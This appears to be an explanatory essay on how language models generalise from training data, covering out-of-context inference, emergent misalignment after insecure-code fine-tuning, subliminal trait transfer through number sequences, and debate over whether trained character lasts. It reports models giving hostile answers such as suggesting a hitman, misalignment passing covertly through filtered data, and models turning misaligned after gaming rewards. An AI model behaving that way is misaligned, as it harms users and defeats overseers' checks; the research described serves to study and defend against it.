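The patterns may not be completely alien to people either. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some of them are entangled with visible features. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes a test in which people guessed, at rates well above chance, the labels computers would give to most of the adversarial images they saw.

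### Facts scattered across examples

Language models can also recover a fact that no single training example contains. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to predict distances between familiar cities and a place called only "City 50337". The distance to Sydney, for instance, was 16,900 kilometres. One distance places the city somewhere on a circle around Sydney, a second narrows it to two points, and a third usually determines which point is right. Together, the distances identified the city as Paris, though no example named it. The researchers used only cities at least 2,000 kilometres away and added noise to the distances so that the model could not just match figures it had memorised.

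The researchers trained the models on about 5,000 examples for each of five hidden cities. When asked which city a label stood for, the models gave the right name 56 per cent of the time, without written reasoning or any distances in the prompt. When asked what people eat there, with dishes from neighbouring countries as the alternatives, they gave the right dish a probability of 57 per cent.

In another task, each training example was a single coin toss. It takes at least 122 tosses to tell a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time from one that lands heads 80 per cent of the time, at 90 per cent confidence. In 22 of 24 cases, the researchers could still tell which coin a model had learned from by asking it about the bias. Models trained on pairs of numbers could often write down the function that linked them, such as *x* + 14.

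A network that only fitted the distances could store a latitude and longitude for City 50337, never connect them with the word "Paris", and have the same loss. The models did make that connection, so that part of the empiricist prediction fails. But they didn't use the discovery as consistently as an idealist would hope. Their predictions got worse for cities within 2,000 kilometres of the hidden one, probably because no such short distances had appeared in training, and they struggled with more complicated functions. What they recovered also wasn't always an improvement on the source, since the coin's bias is the source distribution.

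The models did worse when given up to 200 of the examples in a prompt than when trained on them, so they probably identified the city during training.

The hidden cause can also be a character. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three fictitious chatbots, but on no samples of their conversation. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross gives wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl favours words that begin with vowels. The researchers then asked the model its name in a conversation where its earlier replies were in German, and it could identify itself as Pangolin. It mostly failed with the other two, and replies with many words beginning with vowels made it less likely to answer "Axolotl".

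### From insecure code to a harmful character

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe a less welcome inference, which they first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with insecure code and no mention of the flaw. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code for more than 80 per cent of new requests.

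Betley and colleagues then asked the fine-tuned GPT-4o about other things, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20 per cent of its answers were harmful or hostile, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers. When a user complained about a husband, for example, the fine-tuned model suggested hiring a hitman. GPT-4.1, a later model, gave such answers about half the time after similar training. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

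Models trained on secure code did not become hostile in general. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did comply, but they did not become generally hostile either.

None of the 6,000 examples concerned marriage or government, so on a pure data-fitting view the model should have written insecure code and otherwise stayed the same. It did write insecure code, but its behavior on other subjects changed too. An idealist might have expected the model to treat the security holes as noise and keep writing the competent code it had seen in pretraining. Instead, it learned to reproduce the holes. The idealist prediction was right only in that the model found something general behind its examples.

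Betley and colleagues suggest that it was the intent the examples implied. This fits a wider account, often called persona selection. On this account, a model has to infer what kind of author wrote a passage in order to predict the writing of millions of people. Later training mostly changes which kind of author the model imitates by default.

If this inference resembled Bayes' rule, each example would change the odds as follows:

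new odds of a malicious author = old odds × (probability that a malicious author writes this / probability that a helpful author does)

Suppose the odds that an author is malicious rather than helpful start at one to a million, and a malicious author is twice as likely as a helpful one to hand over insecure code without a warning. Twenty examples multiply the odds by 2^20, a little over a million, which makes them about even. But if a teacher has asked for insecure code, both kinds of author are equally likely to supply it, so all 6,000 examples leave the odds unchanged.

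This account has a weakness. By the same calculation, the odds of a malicious author would be overwhelming after 6,000 examples, so nearly every answer should be hostile, but four-fifths of GPT-4o's answers were not. Perhaps the training also raised the odds of an author who is merely careless, or of one who does harm only in code. There is some evidence for the second possibility, since misaligned answers became more common when the questions asked for replies formatted as Python code.

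Betley and colleagues saw the same dependence on format when they trained models on number sequences. GPT-4o had generated the sequences after being instructed to be evil, and the researchers then removed that instruction from the data. The resulting models were most misaligned when a question was formatted like the training examples. An empiricist would expect this, since a model that fits the source well also captures how authors vary from one kind of document to another.

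The author the model inferred did not exist. Researchers included the security holes to study them, and nobody was trying to hurt a user.

### What changes inside the network

Several teams have looked for this character in models' internal vectors. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that researchers found a single direction separating misaligned from aligned behaviour in a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. When they added that direction to the original model's vectors, up to 50 per cent of its answers became misaligned, and removing it from the misaligned model stopped the behaviour. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites a finding by Soligo and colleagues that models trained on different narrow datasets, such as bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips for extreme sports, end up with nearly the same direction.

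Another team used sparse autoencoders and found a feature it labelled a "toxic persona". According to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, training on insecure code strengthened this feature, which then became active on questions unrelated to code.

The original character also seems to survive in some form. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 per cent. The researchers had extracted a direction for honesty from the model before this training. Steering the misaligned model along that direction cut the rate to 24.2 per cent with one method and 20.8 per cent with another. If the training had destroyed what the model had learned about honesty, the old direction should have had little effect.

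These results show that one internal change can affect many kinds of answer, but they don't show that the change represents a kind of author. A direction representing harmful text in general, whoever wrote it, could produce the same results.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training. If erosion were the only cause, a model without safety training should show no effect. But Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained-only Qwen model on insecure code, and it became misaligned at a higher rate than the post-trained version. They treat that rate with caution because the model answered every question in code, which made it hard to separate hostile answers from merely insecure ones. Erosion could still contribute in models that have safety training.

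*Knowingly Wrong* reports that Soligo and colleagues think the broad solution is easier for the optimiser to learn than the narrow one. Doing harm everywhere might take a single change to the network, while doing harm only in code would take the same change plus a condition on when to apply it. This is the familiar tendency of training to find rules that are easy to learn. Their account is compatible with persona selection, which would explain why one small change is enough.

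Mixing harmless examples into the training data, or training on some afterwards, reduces the misaligned answers. But *Knowingly Wrong* also describes work by Dubiński and colleagues (2026), who found that a model trained this way can pass general tests and still give misaligned answers to prompts that resemble the training text.

### Traits that pass through numbers

Someone who inspected the insecure code could see what was wrong with it, but a model can also pick up a trait from data that shows no visible sign of it. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to prefer owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. After filtering out everything except numbers and punctuation, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the sequences. The copy then named the owl as its favourite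 animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before fine-tuning. Cloud and colleagues call this effect subliminal learning.

Teachers passed on misalignment in the same way. In one test, the teacher had learned to write insecure code, and the researchers deleted 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, from its output. The student still gave misaligned answers about 10 per cent of the time, roughly ten times as often as students of harmless teachers. In another test, the teacher wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only those that were correct and showed no sign of misalignment. The student trained on these solutions gave misaligned answers about 8 per cent of the time.

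The effect generally required the teacher and the student to start from the same base model. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed traits to each other, but they reportedly began with the same parameters. Putting the numbers in the student's prompt instead of training on them did not transfer the trait. So the student did not learn about owls from a clue in the sequences, which distinguishes subliminal learning from inferring an author.

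An invented model with two parameters, *a* and *b*, shows how this could happen. Both parameters start at 0. The numbers the model generates depend on *a* + *b*, and its preference for owls depends on *b* alone. The teacher's training raises *b* to 1, so *a* + *b* is also 1. Any pair that adds up to 1 would let the student match the teacher's numbers, including *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, which would leave its preference for owls unchanged. But gradient descent raises both parameters equally, to 0.5 each, so the student acquires half the teacher's preference. If a different student, whose numbers depended on *a* − *b*, were trained on the same teacher's numbers, it would finish with *b* at −0.5 and a weaker preference for owls than it started with.

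Cloud and colleagues prove a more general result for a teacher that has taken one small training step, *d*, from parameters it shares with the student. Let *J* be the matrix that describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the parameters. If the student minimises its squared distance from the teacher's outputs, its first step is proportional to *J*ᵀ*Jd*. The dot product of the two steps is then proportional to |*Jd*|², which can't be negative. Whatever the inputs are, the student's first step never moves it away from the teacher, and it moves the student closer unless *Jd* is zero.

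The proof concerns small steps, and real fine-tuning takes many. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examines a whole training run. Instructing the teacher to love an animal shifts its internal vectors in a fairly constant direction, and the student learns a closely aligned direction. When Blank and colleagues removed that direction from the teacher while it generated numbers, almost none of the preference passed to the student. For four of the 16 animals tested, including raccoons and frogs, adding the direction did not change the model's stated favourite, and those preferences did not transfer either.

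Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubt that the effect is general. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a form of fine-tuning that freezes a model's parameters and trains a small correction to them. For a 4,000 by 4,000 table of parameters, a rank-8 correction trains 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. In their Qwen models, the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained every parameter. It also depended on the prompt. One student model named the wolf in 50.4 per cent of answers when the prompt began with the standing instructions used in training, and in 12.9 per cent without them. Before training, it named the wolf in 8.9 per cent.

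Blank and colleagues likewise found that traits pass on only under low-rank training (LoRA). This makes sense if a small correction has to reuse changes that affect numbers and animals together. But OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so nobody outside the company can say whether the main GPT-4.1 results depend on LoRA. The condition that both models share a starting point may also be too strict. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports a finding by Aden-Ali and colleagues that ordinary prose, unlike numbers, can carry a trait between models with different architectures.

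Exactly what the student acquires is also uncertain. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that students often shift toward related traits as well as the teacher's own. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that earlier studies used teachers that liked the animal being tested for. A student that had only become more likely to mention owls, for example, would have passed the same test as one that preferred them.

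Training on the numbers changed the student's taste in animals, which would not have happened if training only fitted the examples. Still, the student moved toward its source, quirks included, as an empiricist would predict. A student with different initial parameters generally did not pick up the preference for owls from the same numbers. This weakens the idealist reading that the student recovered something hidden behind its data, because a good learner should be able to reach an ideal from any starting point, given enough evidence.

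### Whether a good character would last

If persona selection makes a model learn related traits together, training it on honest, helpful answers may produce a character that also behaves well in situations the examples never covered. People disagree about whether such a character would persist in a system far more capable than any human.

Pessimists argue that training can select only characters that the model already learned in pretraining. No author in the corpus was superintelligent, and humans wrote even the novels about benevolent superintelligences. Developers would have to reach superintelligence through long reinforcement learning, which builds new mechanisms in the network as well as selecting among existing characters. Pessimists see little reason to expect these mechanisms to preserve the original character's values, or to revise them as people would after careful reflection,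 because solving millions of graded problems is so unlike growing up.

Optimists reply that values don't depend so closely on ability. People of very different intelligence can be compassionate, so a model could become much more capable without becoming less compassionate. They expect reinforcement learning on mathematics and code to strengthen skills and habits such as persistence, and see no reason for it to create a new aim unless the graders reward cheating. Developers can also retrain the character periodically, or add stories to the training data in which powerful AIs act well. Some optimists think the character doesn't have to last indefinitely. They hope for trustworthy AIs that can do research at about human level, a kind of character that human text does describe, and that could help with the harder problem of making more capable models trustworthy.

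Part of the difficulty is that people can behave well for different reasons. One devout person may be kind because the faith demands it, and another because seeing suffering is upsetting. Nobody could tell them apart by their conduct until both lost their faith. Ordinary training examples may likewise leave a model's reasons undetermined, and the difference could show only once the model becomes more capable. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues' concern about simplified values has the same form.

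In most of the model families tested, emergent misalignment becomes more common as models get larger. If good traits generalise in the same way, larger models should extend them more widely too. But training on 6,000 short programs was enough to disturb the character that OpenAI had trained into GPT-4o, which suggests that a trained character may not survive a much longer period of training on something else.

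Reinforcement learning can itself cause the change. *Knowingly Wrong* cites cases in which models became broadly misaligned after learning to game their rewards, including in a developer's production training, and one study in which the rewards had no harmful content. Researchers can therefore test part of the pessimists' argument before a superintelligence exists. They can ask a model questions unrelated to the training task before and after a long run of reinforcement learning, and repeat the run with graders that are harder to fool.
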